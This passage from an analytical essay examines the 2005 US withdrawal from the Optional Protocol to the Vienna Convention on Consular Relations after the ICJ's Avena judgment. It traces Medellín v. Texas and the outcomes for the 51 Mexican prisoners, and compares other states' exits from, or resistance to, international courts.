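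Simma and Hoppe (2005), in *From LaGrand and Avena to Medellin*, call the Torres case "a welcome first". Simma was a judge at the ICJ and had represented Germany in LaGrand, so he was not a neutral observer, but the description is fair. Oklahoma's judges gave Torres his review without an Act of Congress, and they finished it six months after the United States left the Protocol.

### Why the Supreme Court would not enforce the judgment

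Medellín relied on the Avena judgment and President Bush's memorandum when he asked the Texas courts a second time for habeas corpus, a procedure in which a prisoner challenges the lawfulness of his detention. The state's highest criminal court dismissed the application because it held that neither the judgment nor the memorandum was federal law that could override the Texas limits on repeated applications.

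This outcome had been in doubt. Writing for the American Society of International Law in 2005, Kirgis had argued that a president cannot, strictly speaking, "order" state courts to reopen cases, but that they could not refuse to give effect to his decision, because federal foreign policy overrides conflicting state action.

The US Supreme Court had already ruled in 2006, in a case about foreigners not covered by the Avena judgment, that the Consular Convention did not override state rules on late claims. Medellín therefore had to show that the ICJ's judgment bound Texas courts whether or not American judges agreed with it. The Supreme Court rejected his claim by six votes to three in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). Chief Justice John Roberts wrote the opinion for five of the six.

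Roberts accepted that the judgment bound the United States under international law. But under American law, a treaty can bind the country towards other countries without being law in its own courts. It becomes domestic law only if Congress passes a statute to implement it, or if the treaty conveys an intention that it be "self-executing", meaning that courts can apply it directly, and the United States ratifies it on that basis. Congress had passed no such statute, so Medellín had to show that the Protocol, the UN Charter or the ICJ's Statute conveyed that intention.

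Roberts found that the Protocol only grants jurisdiction. It determines which court hears a dispute, but does not cover what happens to the decision afterwards.

Article 94 of the Charter contains a duty to comply, but Roberts read its words "undertakes to comply" as a promise that the president and Congress would act, not as an instruction to judges. He found support in the article's only remedy, a diplomatic appeal to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto. If American courts had to enforce every ICJ judgment automatically, the president and Congress could no longer choose whether and how to comply.

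That last step would be weak as an account of international law, because Article 94 makes no exception for states with a veto. It is more persuasive on the question before the justices, which was whether the Senate meant to give foreign judges' decisions immediate force in American courts.

Under the ICJ's Statute, only states can be parties to a case, and a decision binds only those parties. Medellín, as an individual, could not be a party. Roberts also noted that although the Protocol then had 47 parties and the Convention 171, neither Medellín nor his supporters had identified one country that treated ICJ judgments as binding in its own courts.

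Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting with two colleagues, thought that a treaty's silence about how it takes effect in domestic law proved little. Countries bring treaties into their law in different ways, so the drafters of a treaty for many countries have little reason to specify how each should do it. Justice John Paul Stevens agreed with the majority's result but not all of its reasoning, and he urged Texas to give Medellín a review anyway.

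The remaining question was whether Bush had the authority to issue the memorandum. A president's power to act must come from Congress or the Constitution. Under a framework that Justice Robert Jackson set out in 1952, that power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has neither granted nor denied the authority, and smallest when the president acts against Congress's will. The government argued that the treaties authorised Bush to carry out the judgment, but Roberts put the memorandum in the weakest category. He reasoned that when the United States ratifies a treaty that is not self-executing, it understands that the treaty will have no domestic effect by itself, and a president acting alone cannot give it that effect.

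The government also pointed to the long practice of presidents settling legal claims with foreign governments. Roberts replied that those settlements concerned civil claims, and that presidents had no comparable history of directing state courts to reopen final criminal judgments. Medellín's own argument was that the president must "take care" that the laws are faithfully executed, but it failed because Avena was not domestic law.

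None of this reasoning depends on the withdrawal, because the three treaties and the Constitution would have read the same if the United States had stayed in the Protocol. This is the best evidence that the withdrawal did not cause the failure in Texas. Congress could have removed the obstacle by statute at any time, before or after 2005.

The federal government's position in Medellín's case is also evidence against the idea that it had left in order to ignore the ICJ. The Solicitor General, who represents the federal government in the Supreme Court, argued on Medellín's side, while Virginia and 27 other states supported Texas. The government was partly defending presidential power, since it still maintained that courts could not enforce the judgment on their own. But more than two years after the withdrawal, it was asking for Medellín to have his review, whereas in 1998 it had opposed even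 a stay of execution for Breard.

### Back to the ICJ, and then to Congress

In June 2008, Mexico returned to the ICJ and asked it to interpret the Avena judgment and, in the meantime, to halt the executions of Medellín and four other men. The US withdrawal did not prevent this, because Article 60 of the Court's Statute lets either party to a judgment request an interpretation, and the Court needs no new consent to give one.

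On 16 July 2008 the ICJ ordered the United States to ensure that none of the five was executed before its final ruling unless he had first received his review (UN News, *UN World Court orders United States to stay executions of Mexican nationals*, 2008). Texas executed Medellín on 5 August. In January 2009 the ICJ found that his execution had breached the July order. The Government of Mexico's *Judgment of the International Court of Justice of 31 March 2004* (2018) cites this ruling among Mexico's grievances.

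Mexico argued that the duty to provide review fell on every American authority, including state courts. The ICJ did not adopt that interpretation. It said it had not decided in 2004 whether American courts must apply its judgment directly, so there was nothing on that point to interpret. It added that the United States still had to provide the reviews, but left it to decide which branch of government would arrange them. The ICJ and the US Supreme Court therefore did not contradict each other on whether the judgment took effect automatically in Texas.

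That left the matter to Congress. The Consular Notification Compliance Act was pending there in 2011 when Texas prepared to execute Humberto Leal García, another of the 51. The federal government supported his request for a delay so that Congress could consider the bill. The Supreme Court refused by five votes to four, saying it had to apply existing law, not law that Congress might later pass. Texas executed him on 7 July 2011. The Death Penalty Information Center reports that members of Congress have introduced such bills repeatedly and that Congress has never passed one.

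Mexico wrote to the Security Council in 2014, 2017 and 2018 and received no reply. Expecting an American veto there, it took the matter to the General Assembly. The UN General Assembly's *63rd plenary meeting* (2018) reproduces the December 2018 debate, in which the American delegate said that the United States was still taking steps on Avena, that officials had urged US states to act, and that the president's budget request for 2019 included implementing legislation. She objected to raising a dispute between two countries in the Assembly, but she did not say that the judgment no longer mattered because the United States had left the Protocol.

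The Assembly called for compliance by 69 votes to 4, with 66 abstentions. Only Israel, Liberia and the Marshall Islands voted with the United States. Several abstaining states, including France, Australia and Singapore, said that ICJ judgments must be obeyed. France thought that Mexico should have gone to the Security Council, and Singapore complained that Mexico had presented the resolution too late for proper consultation. Australia accepted that the United States was acting in good faith.

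By then, presidents of both parties had said that the United States should carry out the judgment, though one can doubt how hard they tried. But the federal executive, which had decided to leave the Protocol, did not control Congress, where the bills failed, or Texas, where the executions took place.

### What happened to the 51 prisoners

Matching the 51 names against the outcomes that the Death Penalty Information Center had recorded by 22 September 2025 gives the following count.

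| Outcome | Prisoners | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Executed | 6 | All in Texas: Medellín (2008), Leal (2011), Tamayo and Hernández (2014), Cárdenas (2017), Moreno Ramos (2018) |
| Died in custody | 2 | California (2009), Texas (2019) |
| No longer under a death sentence | 22 | California 9, Texas 5, Illinois 3, and one each in Arizona, Arkansas, Nevada, Oklahoma and Oregon |
| Still under a death sentence | At most 21 | California 17, Texas 3, Ohio 1 |

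The last figure is an upper limit because the centre lists only court decisions it considers noteworthy and may have left some out. One of those remaining is Héctor Ayala, whom the Habeas Corpus Resource Center's *Persons Under Sentence of Death in California* (2025) listed that October. Earlier counts fit the same trend. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Why is Medellin v. Dretke before the Supreme Court?*, written when Medellín's case first reached the justices, counted 44 still facing execution. Mexico's Foreign Ministry counted 33 in November 2017, in *Foreign Ministry Reports on the Mexican Capital Legal Assistance Program*.

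None of the six men Texas executed had received the review the ICJ ordered. They included Roberto Moreno Ramos, whom the Court had tried to protect with its February 2003 order. The same order covered César Fierro, who survived. A Texas court set aside his death sentence in 2019 because his jury had been unable to properly weigh the evidence in his favour, and the United States deported him to Mexico the following year.

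The consular breach clearly figured in the outcome for only three of the 22 men who left death row, so it would be wrong to count all 22 as examples of compliance. Two of the three were Torres and Rafael Camargo, who was on death row in Arkansas. Camargo's consular claim led to a deal in August 2004 in which he gave up further appeals in return for a life sentence.

The third, Carlos Pérez Gutiérrez, got his review after the United States had withdrawn and the Supreme Court had ruled against Medellín. In 2012 Nevada's supreme court sent his case back for a hearing on whether the breach had harmed him. In 2020 it decided, by four votes to three, that the breach had led to ineffective help from his lawyers, and it upheld the reversal of his death sentence. He is now serving life without parole. Nevada's judges gave this review voluntarily. The state's attorney general had earlier joined other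 states in supporting Texas against Medellín, arguing that state courts could not be forced to give one.

The other 19 men left death row for reasons that had little to do with the World Court. The governor of Illinois spared three of them in January 2003, two days after Mexico filed its case, when he emptied the state's death row. Two had been under 18 when they committed their crimes, and courts found that four others were intellectually disabled. Vicente Benavides went free in 2018 after California's supreme court found that his conviction was based on false forensic evidence.

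Consular help may still have contributed in some of these cases. Carlos Avena, for whom the ICJ case is named, escaped execution because a federal court ruled in 2019 that his trial lawyer had failed to look for and present evidence in his favour. Consulates often help to find such evidence, and the centre recorded Mexican consular involvement in all 22 cases. Mexico's legal aid programme, which began in 2000, reported by 2017 that 1,014 of the 1,150 Mexicans it had helped had avoided the death penalty. This does not prove that the programme was responsible, because many people who face a capital charge never receive a death sentence anyway.

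The largest contrast in the table is between Texas, which executed six of its fifteen prisoners, and California, which had more of the prisoners and executed none. The ICJ judgment, the Supreme Court's ruling and the withdrawal applied equally to both, but the states differed in how readily they carry out death sentences. California has not executed anyone since 2006.

### What the dates cannot settle

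The Death Penalty Information Center's *Executions of Foreign Nationals* lists 15 executions of foreigners in the seven years from Breard's death to the US withdrawal from the Protocol in March 2005, and 13 in the two decades that followed. This fall is not good evidence that leaving the Protocol helped, because executions of Americans also became rarer over much of the same period.

The timing makes it hard to isolate any effect of the withdrawal. Bush signed his memorandum on 28 February 2005, the Supreme Court banned executions for crimes committed as juveniles on 1 March, and Rice sent her letter on 7 March. All three could have changed what happened to foreign prisoners, and the ruling certainly did. Poor compliance may also have led to the withdrawal, since the government left partly because it expected to keep losing cases about breaches that it could not easily put right.

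Long delays also make the comparison harder. Arizona did not formally tell the LaGrand brothers about their rights until 17 years after their arrest. Police arrested all 51 Avena prisoners before the judgment, so the outcomes in the table cannot show whether police behaved better or worse after the United States left. Any effect of the withdrawal on police would appear in what officers told foreigners they arrested after 2005.

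There is little evidence on whether the United States complied, and most of it predates the withdrawal or does not separate the two periods. New York City police logged a consular notification in only four of more than 53,000 arrests of foreigners in 1997, according to records from a lawsuit there. Some officers may have told people of their rights without recording it, but hardly enough to explain so low a figure. Among more than 160 death sentences for foreigners, researchers have found only seven cases in which the authorities complied fully with Article 36. Those cases span decades and are a poor guide to ordinary arrests, though police would presumably take more care when a suspect might face execution.

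The formal rules did not weaken after 2005. The State Department treats notification as a duty under customary international law, which would bind the United States even without the Convention. Separate agreements with about 50 countries require the police to notify the consulate whether or not the prisoner wants it. Since December 2014, federal judges have also had to tell defendants at their first appearance that foreigners can ask to have their consulate notified. That rule does not cover state courts.

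The Death Penalty Information Center's *Foreign Nationals* says that there has been progress in informing police forces of their duties, but officers who have been trained may still not notify anyone. There seems to be no national audit that measures notification the same way before and after 2005. Without one, it is unclear whether police became more careful after the withdrawal. Even if they did, they might have improved faster under the threat of further lawsuits. The record of one country cannot settle this, because nobody can observe what police would have done if the United States had not withdrawn.

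The people most likely to have lost out from the withdrawal are foreigners whom the Avena judgment did not cover. The International Court of Justice's *Avena Mexico vs USA* names two of them, Víctor Miranda Guerrero and Tonatihu Aguilar Saucedo, whom the Court would not let Mexico add to its case. Until the withdrawal took effect, Mexico could still have brought a new case on their behalf. The ruling of 1 March 2005 spared Aguilar from execution because he had been a juvenile at the time of his crime. Of the 44 Mexicans under sentence of death in September 2025, at least 23 were not covered by the ICJ's order, and Mexico can no longer use the Protocol to seek one for them.

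## Other withdrawals and other designs compared

The American record under the Consular Protocol cannot show by itself whether the protocol's optional design explains the US withdrawal. Two comparisons help. Some other states lost cases under the same kind of protocol and stayed in it. The United States has also accepted courts under quite different designs, including some that it could not leave without leaving the whole treaty, and it found ways to resist several of those too.

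### Nicaragua and the end of the American declaration

In the early 1980s the United States armed and trained the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government, and helped mine Nicaraguan harbours. Nicaragua sued in April 1984 under the optional clause. The ICJ rejected the American attempt to exclude the case without the six months' notice that the United States had promised.

The American lawyers had a better argument about Nicaragua's own consent, since only a state that has accepted the same obligation can sue under the optional clause. Nicaragua had signed a declaration in 1929 accepting the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice's predecessor, but the League of Nations had no record of receiving the ratification that would have made it binding. According to the summary of the ICJ's *Case Concerning Military and Paramilitary Activities in and Against Nicaragua*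 (1984), the judges decided that the declaration had kept a "potential effect", which became real when Nicaragua joined the United Nations in 1945. They also relied on nearly forty years of official publications that listed Nicaragua as bound.

Five of the sixteen judges disagreed. They came from the United States, Britain, West Germany, Italy and Japan, which is unlikely to have reassured Washington about the Court. But Nicaragua had also invoked a 1956 friendship and commerce treaty, which let either country take disputes about the treaty to the ICJ. Only two judges thought this clause gave the Court no jurisdiction. Overall, the judges voted fifteen to one that the Court could hear the case.

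The United States withdrew from the proceedings in January 1985. On 7 October it gave notice that it would end its declaration altogether, and this time it respected the six-month notice period, so the declaration lapsed on 7 April 1986. The State Department gave several reasons, including that few other countries had made such declarations and that the United States had never managed to use its own to bring another state to court, although three states had used it to sue the United States. Ende (1986), in *Reaccepting the Compulsory Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice*, thought the main reason was probably a belief that the Court's membership was hostile to American interests.

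The complaint about never being able to sue was weaker than it looked. The law professor Anthony D'Amato pointed out in *The United States Should Accept, by a New Declaration, the General Compulsory Jurisdiction of the World Court* (1986) that the 1946 declaration excluded any matter that the United States itself judged to be domestic. Because declarations are reciprocal, a state that the United States sued could invoke the same exclusion, as Bulgaria did in a case about an airliner shot down in 1955. D'Amato reports that the US government considered suing on several occasions but decided against it because it feared this response.

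Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, raised a more serious objection when he wrote to D'Amato that "clever drafting" could not protect a state from judges who might refuse to give its reservations their intended effect. D'Amato accepted that the Court had interpreted its jurisdiction broadly but saw no evidence that it had ignored clear words. The State Department made a similar complaint after Avena, and in both cases the government objected more to how the Court had interpreted its consent than to having consented.

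The case continued after the US declaration ended in April 1986. That June, with no American representatives present, the ICJ ruled that the United States had broken customary rules against the use of force and against intervention in other countries, and that it owed reparation. Those rules bound the United States both before and after the declaration ended. The United States never paid, and in 1991 a new Nicaraguan government, which wanted better relations with Washington, dropped the claim.

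The United States withdrew only partially from the Court. The State Department said in 1985 that it would keep taking part in cases under treaty clauses, and in February 1987 the United States used one of these clauses to sue Italy over the treatment of an American-owned factory in Sicily. It lost the case in 1989 but stayed in the treaty.

France did much the same a decade earlier. Australia and New Zealand sued it in 1973 over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the Pacific. France refused to appear, and in January 1974 it ended its optional-clause declaration. The Court closed both cases that December, after French leaders had publicly committed to stopping such tests. So the United States is not the only country to have withdrawn after being sued over a security matter. Optional-clause declarations are the form of consent most vulnerable to such withdrawals, because they cover almost any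 legal dispute, including disputes about weapons and wars that few governments want judges to decide.

### The two exits of October 2018

Thirteen years after it left the Consular Protocol, the United States was still a party to the Diplomatic Protocol, the matching instrument on embassies and diplomats, and was sued under it.

In December 2017 President Trump announced that the American embassy in Israel would move from Tel Aviv to Jerusalem. Palestine joined the Diplomatic Protocol the following March and filed a case on 28 September 2018. Palestine argued that the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations requires an embassy to be on the host country's territory, and that Jerusalem, whose status is disputed, did not qualify. On 3 October national security adviser Bolton announced that the United States would leave the Protocol but "remains a party to the underlying Vienna Convention" (Bolton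 2018, *Remarks On the Withdrawal from the Optional Protocol on Dispute Resolution*). The formal letter followed on 12 October. It gave no notice period and, apart from the name of the treaty, repeated the operative words of the letter Rice had sent in 2005.

The United States hardly needed to leave the Protocol to defend itself. It did not recognise Palestine as a state, and it had told the UN in May 2018 that it would not consider itself to have treaty relations with Palestine under the Protocol. The notes to *Palestine Brings a Case Against the United States* (2019) mention another possible defence, a rule that the ICJ will not decide a case if doing so would require it to rule on the legal interests of an absent third state, here Israel. The law professor Chimène Keitner, writing in October 2018, compared the withdrawal to tearing up a contract with other people because an outsider had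 claimed a breach. The comparison is fair because the withdrawal letter ended the Protocol between the United States and every other party, including allies that had no dispute with it over Jerusalem.

The case stayed on the ICJ's list of cases. In 2021 the judges postponed a hearing at Palestine's request so that the two sides could try to negotiate.

Earlier on 3 October 2018, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo had announced that the United States was terminating its Treaty of Amity with Iran, a decision he called "39 years overdue". The two countries signed the treaty in 1955, when the Shah was in power, and Iran had used it in July 2018 to bring a case against the United States at the ICJ. On the morning of Pompeo's announcement, the court ordered the United States to exempt some humanitarian goods and aircraft safety equipment from the sanctions it was reimposing on Iran.

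The Treaty of Amity contained its own ICJ clause, so the United States could not drop the Court and keep the rest. It ended the whole treaty, on the one year's notice that the text required. The built-in clause did not hold the United States better than a protocol would have, but the United States gave up little by leaving. Keitner describes the treaty as having been dead in practice for decades, since the two countries had almost no trade or investment left for it to protect. A clause inside a treaty deters withdrawal only as far as the state still wants the treaty. By contrast, the United States kept both Vienna conventions, which protect American diplomats and prisoners everywhere.

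As the Congressional Research Service (2018) pointed out, the notice did not affect Iran's cases, which were already before the ICJ. The court confirmed in 2021 that it could hear the sanctions case. In 2023, in an older case about frozen Iranian assets, it ruled that the United States had breached the treaty and owed compensation, but that the court had no jurisdiction over the largest sum, which belonged to Iran's central bank.

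Bolton presented all this as the continuation of a consistent American policy of rejecting the Court's jurisdiction. Keitner disputes that, and the record supports her. The United States sued Italy at the Court in 1987, and it stayed in the Diplomatic Protocol for thirteen years after leaving the Consular Protocol. The Congressional Research Service put the number of US agreements with ICJ clauses at more than 80. Bolton announced a review of all of them, but no wave of withdrawals followed. Each American exit came after a lawsuit and covered only the instrument that the other side had used.

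### Colombia and the year of notice

Apart from the United States, Colombia is the clearest case of a state leaving because it had lost. Nicaragua sued it in December 2001 over islands and waters in the western Caribbean. Colombia had expected the case and ended its optional-clause declaration the day before, but Nicaragua could still rely on the Pact of Bogotá, to which Colombia also belonged. On 19 November 2012 the ICJ confirmed Colombia's title to the disputed islands but gave Nicaragua a large share of the surrounding sea.

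Eight days later Colombia gave notice that it was leaving the Pact. President Juan Manuel Santos called the ruling a serious error of judgment, according to Colombia Reports, but insisted that Colombia did not mean to abandon peaceful ways of settling disputes. The Colombian weekly *Semana* gave a more practical reason for leaving, which was to block new claims by Nicaragua.

Under the Pact, a state may leave on one year's notice, and leaving has no effect on proceedings that began before the notice. Colombia took the second rule to mean that notice barred any proceedings that began after it. On 26 November 2013, with one day of the notice year left, Nicaragua sued again and accused Colombia of violating the waters Nicaragua had won.

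Colombia's argument had some basis. As the International Court of Justice (2016) records, Colombia pointed out that other treaties expressly protect cases filed during the notice period, so the drafters of the Pact could have done the same. It added that nobody had objected when El Salvador left the Pact in 1973 with a notice worded to take effect at once, or when Colombia's own notice used similar wording.

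Nicaragua replied that 41 of the Pact's 60 articles deal with procedures for settling disputes, so if the notice ended their effect immediately, almost nothing would apply during the year the Pact was supposed to remain in force. The judges agreed. The key step in the summary of the International Court of Justice's *Alleged Violations of Sovereign Rights and Maritime Spaces in the Caribbean Sea* (2016) is that only the end of the treaty, a year after the notice of withdrawal, affects jurisdiction, and the notice itself does not.

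Colombia's exit may therefore have brought on the litigation it was supposed to prevent, because a government about to lose access to a court has good reason to file quickly. Nicaragua had already filed another case in September 2013, about the seabed further out. Colombia defended both cases long after it left, losing the one about violations in 2022 and winning the one about the seabed in 2023.

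Colombia's underlying obligations did not change either. It still had to comply with the 2012 judgment and the customary law of the sea, but it had not done so when Nicaragua sued in 2013. Instead, it had proposed a treaty to deal with the judgment's effects and declared a zone of its own that overlapped with Nicaragua's waters.

After El Salvador withdrew, it agreed with Honduras in 1986 to submit their long-running border dispute to the ICJ, which decided it in 1992. A state that leaves a system of advance consent can still consent to a particular case, but the other side can no longer bring the case without that consent.

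### States that lost and stayed

Looking only at withdrawals gives a distorted picture because it leaves out states that lost a case and did not withdraw. Several states did this under the two Vienna protocols.

Iran has the worst record. It lost the hostages case in 1980 under both protocols, ignored the order to release its prisoners, and did not leave afterwards. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Optional Protocol to the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations* still lists it as a party. A state can evidently stay in a protocol while disobeying the Court, so membership is not a reliable measure of compliance.

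Pakistan is the closest comparison to the United States because it also lost a death-penalty case under the Consular Protocol, over the same article. Pakistani forces arrested Kulbhushan Jadhav, an Indian citizen, in March 2016 and accused him of spying and terrorism. Pakistan refused every Indian request to visit him, and a military court sentenced him to death in April 2017. India sued in May, and within ten days the ICJ ordered Pakistan not to execute him while the case was pending.

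Pakistan argued that Article 36 does not protect spies, and that a 2008 agreement with India let each country decide for itself whether to grant consular access in security cases. In July 2019 the Court rejected both arguments by fifteen votes to one. As in Avena, it refused to annul the conviction but ordered the country to review and reconsider it by means of its own choosing.

Pakistan had obeyed the interim order. It allowed an Indian diplomat to see Jadhav that September, and in 2021 its parliament passed a law that let him ask a civilian high court to review his case. India complained that officials had listened in on the visit and that the law was inadequate, so Pakistan's compliance was far from exemplary. But the US Congress has never passed a statute for the Avena prisoners, and Pakistan seems to have stayed in the Protocol.

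The two countries' situations differed in ways that weaken the contrast. One prisoner in military custody is easier to deal with than 51 spread over nine states with their own courts. Pakistan also had less freedom to ignore a judgment than the United States did, and it may want to use the Protocol against India one day. Even so, Pakistan kept Jadhav alive under the same Protocol that the United States left in 2005, which seriously weakens the claim that an optional protocol fails as soon as a state loses under it.

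France had less to complain about, because it won its case. Equatorial Guinea joined the Diplomatic Protocol in November 2014, while French courts were pursuing its vice-president for laundering stolen public money, and sued France in 2016. It claimed that a mansion on the Avenue Foch in Paris, which French judges had seized, was an embassy building. The ICJ accepted jurisdiction over that question under the Protocol and ruled by nine votes to seven in December 2020 that the mansion had never acquired diplomatic status. France could have seen the suit as an abuse, much as the United States saw Palestine's, and it had withdrawn its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction in 1974, but this time it defended the case.

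Equatorial Guinea, which had lost its earlier case, also returned to the Court, suing over the same mansion under the UN convention against corruption. In September 2025 the Court refused, by thirteen votes to two, to block the mansion's sale while the case was pending, according to the NUS Centre for International Law's *International Courts and Tribunals Bulletin Issue 3* (2025).

No other state seems to have followed the United States out of either protocol. The Dutch database lists only the American notice of withdrawal from the Diplomatic Protocol. The evidence for the Consular Protocol is thinner, but there is no sign of another withdrawal. Between the two American exits, eight states and Palestine joined the Diplomatic Protocol. One of the eight was Romania, which had firmly opposed compulsory jurisdiction in 1963. The database lists no new members since the second exit, and the American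 withdrawals may have made the protocols less attractive to newcomers.

### The World Trade Organization

If the weakness was that states could leave dispute settlement while staying in the treaty, a treaty that does not allow this should do better. The World Trade Organization (WTO), founded in 1995, is the obvious test case. Its members accept dispute settlement when they join and cannot opt out of it or make a reservation. A member that no longer wants to be bound by it must leave the organisation, which it may do on six months' notice.

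The World Trade Organization's dispute system has had more power over large states than most international courts. A complaint goes to a panel, usually of three people, and the loser could appeal to a standing Appellate Body of seven. Members adopt the ruling unless all of them, including the winner, agree not to, so the loser cannot veto it. If the loser does not comply, the winner may get permission to raise tariffs against it.

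The United States won and lost many cases at the WTO, including a long series of losses over how it calculated extra duties on goods it considered unfairly cheap. Successive administrations complained that the Appellate Body was creating obligations members had never agreed to, treating its own past reports as binding precedent, and taking longer than the 90 days the rules allowed. The first complaint is close to what the State Department said about the ICJ in 1985 and 2005.

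The United States stopped the WTO's Appellate Body from hearing appeals by blocking appointments to it. It remained a WTO member and so kept its access to other countries' markets on agreed terms. Members appoint the body's judges by consensus, so one objection is enough to stop an appointment. The Obama administration blocked the reappointment of a judge in 2016, and from 2017 the Trump administration refused to let members fill any vacancy. In December 2019 the body fell below the three judges it needs to hear an appeal, and by the end of November 2020 it had none.

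WTO panels still issue reports, but a losing country can now appeal to a body that cannot hear the appeal, which leaves the report without binding force. In 2020, the European Union, China and other members agreed to send appeals between themselves to arbitration instead, but the United States did not join.

Blocking appointments to the Appellate Body arguably hurt other members more than a US withdrawal would have, because it also took away the right of appeal in their disputes with each other. After the United States left the Consular Protocol, by contrast, India could still use it to sue Pakistan. The United States could block the Appellate Body because appointments required consensus, not because jurisdiction was compulsory. ICJ judges are elected by a majority in the General Assembly and the Security Council, with no veto, so the United States could not have emptied that court in the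 same way.

### The law of the sea

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea falls between these designs. A state that joins accepts compulsory settlement but can choose between the ICJ, a special tribunal in Hamburg and arbitration. If two states have not chosen the same forum, their dispute goes to arbitration. The convention bans reservations but lists subjects that a state may exclude by declaration, including sea boundaries, historic title to waters, military activities and some law enforcement.

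China joined the convention in 1996 and in 2006 excluded every kind of dispute the list allowed. The Philippines nevertheless brought an arbitration against China in January 2013 over the South China Sea. The Philippines' lawyers asked whether China's claim to historic rights inside its "nine-dash line" was compatible with the convention, and whether various reefs and rocks could generate wide zones of sea. They avoided asking who owned any island or where a boundary ran.

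China refused to take part and argued in a published paper that the real dispute was about sovereignty and boundaries, which lay outside the tribunal's power. The convention lets a tribunal decide on its own jurisdiction and proceed when a party is absent. In July 2016 the arbitrators ruled for the Philippines on most points but declined to rule on a standoff between the two countries' ships at one shoal because it was a military activity. China declared the award null and void and has kept its artificial islands.

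A state may leave the law of the sea convention on one year's notice. China has not, presumably because the convention also gives it benefits such as exclusive rights to fish and drill off its own coast. The built-in design therefore had limited success. China stayed bound and a tribunal reached a decision, which the Philippines and its allies have cited ever since, but China did not comply. Keitner notes that American officials who urged China to accept the decision had a credibility problem, because the United States had refused to appear against Nicaragua.

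A state that refuses to appear does not always defy the tribunal completely. Russia stayed away when the Netherlands sued it under the same convention in 2013 for seizing a Greenpeace ship during a protest at an Arctic oil platform. Within months it released the crew under an amnesty, which it did not present as obedience to the tribunal in Hamburg, and in 2019 it paid 2.7 million euros to settle the matter. The convention's wording was the same as in the South China Sea case, so the difference in outcome is probably due more to the much smaller stakes.

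### Reservations to the Genocide Convention

Article IX of the 1948 Genocide Convention is an ordinary compromissory clause, which sends disputes under the treaty to the ICJ. But the text does not forbid reservations, and the Court advised in 1951 that a state could make one if it was compatible with the convention's purpose. Many states have used reservations to join without accepting Article IX. The United States did this in 1988, forty years after signing, with a reservation that requires its specific consent to each case.

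The Court has upheld these reservations. When Yugoslavia sued ten NATO members in 1999 over the bombing of its territory, the Court struck out the cases against the United States and Spain within weeks because both had excluded Article IX. In March 2025, Sudan sued the United Arab Emirates, accusing it of arming a militia responsible for genocide in Darfur. The Emirates had also made a reservation, and the Court removed the case from its list on 5 May 2025, according to the Swedish legal database lagen.nu.

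A government that excludes the Court's jurisdiction by reservation when it joins a treaty does not need to withdraw later, so it leaves no record like Rice's letter. Counting only withdrawals would therefore make Article IX look more durable than the Consular Protocol, although the United States has avoided the Court's jurisdiction under both. The two cases differ mostly in timing. States that expect to be sued exclude the clause at the start, while those that expect to be plaintiffs, as the United States did in 1963, accept it and later find themselves defendants.

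States also sometimes accept jurisdiction they had previously refused. The Soviet Union withdrew its reservation to Article IX of the Genocide Convention in 1989, when Mikhail Gorbachev wanted to show respect for international law. Ukraine relied on that decision to sue Russia after the invasion of February 2022. The ICJ ordered Russia to suspend its military operations, and Russia continued them. However, Russia defended itself in the later hearings and has not left the convention.

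A reservation also does not stop a state from using the Court when it suits. Article 63 of the ICJ's Statute lets any party to a treaty intervene in someone else's case to argue about what the treaty means. The United States did this in March 2026 in South Africa's genocide case against Israel, according to Common Dreams' *US Joins ICJ Case to Claim Genocide Allegations Against Israel 'False'* (2026). It did so even though no one can sue it under the same convention without its permission.

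### Exits in 2025 and 2026

That intervention came during the broadest American retreat from international bodies in decades. Early in his second term, President Trump ordered a review of every organisation and treaty the United States belonged to. In January 2026 he directed its withdrawal from 66 organisations, 31 of them part of the UN, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026). Verfassungsblog's *Retreating from Internationalism* (2026) found the practical effect hard to measure because the administration had already stopped working with some of these organisations.

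The United States does not seem to have withdrawn from any of its remaining ICJ clauses in 2025 or 2026, although a notice under an obscure treaty could easily go unreported. That may be because the January order concerned participation and funding, and an unused court clause costs no money. If the pattern since 1984 holds, a clause is at risk of US withdrawal when a state uses it.

The American campaign against the International Criminal Court (ICC) is evidence about whether outside pressure can make states leave a court. Unlike the ICJ, which settles disputes between states, the ICC tries individuals for war crimes, genocide and similar offences. The United States has never joined. In July 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced a campaign to dismantle the threat he said the court posed to American sovereignty, including pressure on its 125 members to withdraw. On 22 September Trump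 called on all of them to do so (Anderson 2026, *The US campaign against the ICC is heating up*).

By then, five states had announced their departure within about a year, according to *As Trump squeezes the International Criminal Court, more countries are leaving* (Quell, 2026). Chad is the clearest example of pressure. On 23 July an American official phoned its foreign minister and asked Chad to reconsider its membership, and four days later Chad said it would leave. Venezuela followed in August, while its government was in talks backed by the United States. US forces had captured Venezuela's former president in January. The military governments of Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger had announced their exits in 2025, before Rubio's campaign, and accused the court of neocolonial repression.

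Pressure has also had limited effect. Hungary announced its departure in 2025, but after an election its new parliament voted to stay. Five departures out of 125 members is few, but the campaign is only a few months old and may yet produce more. As at the ICJ, withdrawal is not retroactive. The Philippines left in 2019 while the ICC was investigating killings in its war on drugs, and its former president, Rodrigo Duterte, is now in custody in the Netherlands awaiting trial.

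The Rome Statute, which created the ICC, allows no reservations. Because the treaty exists to establish the court, no member can leave the court and stay in the treaty. Some states have left anyway. Chad's exit shows that a member can also leave because a powerful non-member can offer or withhold something it wants, even without an optional clause or a lost case.

The table leaves out the ICC and sets the other cases side by side.

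| Design | State and trigger | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Optional-clause declaration | France, sued over nuclear tests in 1973 | Ended the declaration in 1974. The Court closed the cases after France undertook to stop atmospheric tests |
| Optional-clause declaration | United States, sued by Nicaragua in 1984 | Ended the declaration on six months' notice. The Court ruled against it anyway, and it did not comply |
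| Regional treaty on settling disputes | Colombia, after a partial loss to Nicaragua in 2012 | Left on one year's notice. Nicaragua filed two more cases within the year |
| Optional protocol | Iran, after losing the hostages case in 1980 | Stayed in the Diplomatic Protocol and ignored the order to release the hostages |
| Optional protocol | United States, after losing Avena in 2004 | Left the Consular Protocol, stayed in the convention |
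| Optional protocol | Pakistan, after losing the Jadhav case in 2019 | Seems to have stayed, and passed a law allowing a review |
| Optional protocol | United States, sued by Palestine in 2018 | Left the Diplomatic Protocol, stayed in the convention. The case remained on the Court's list |
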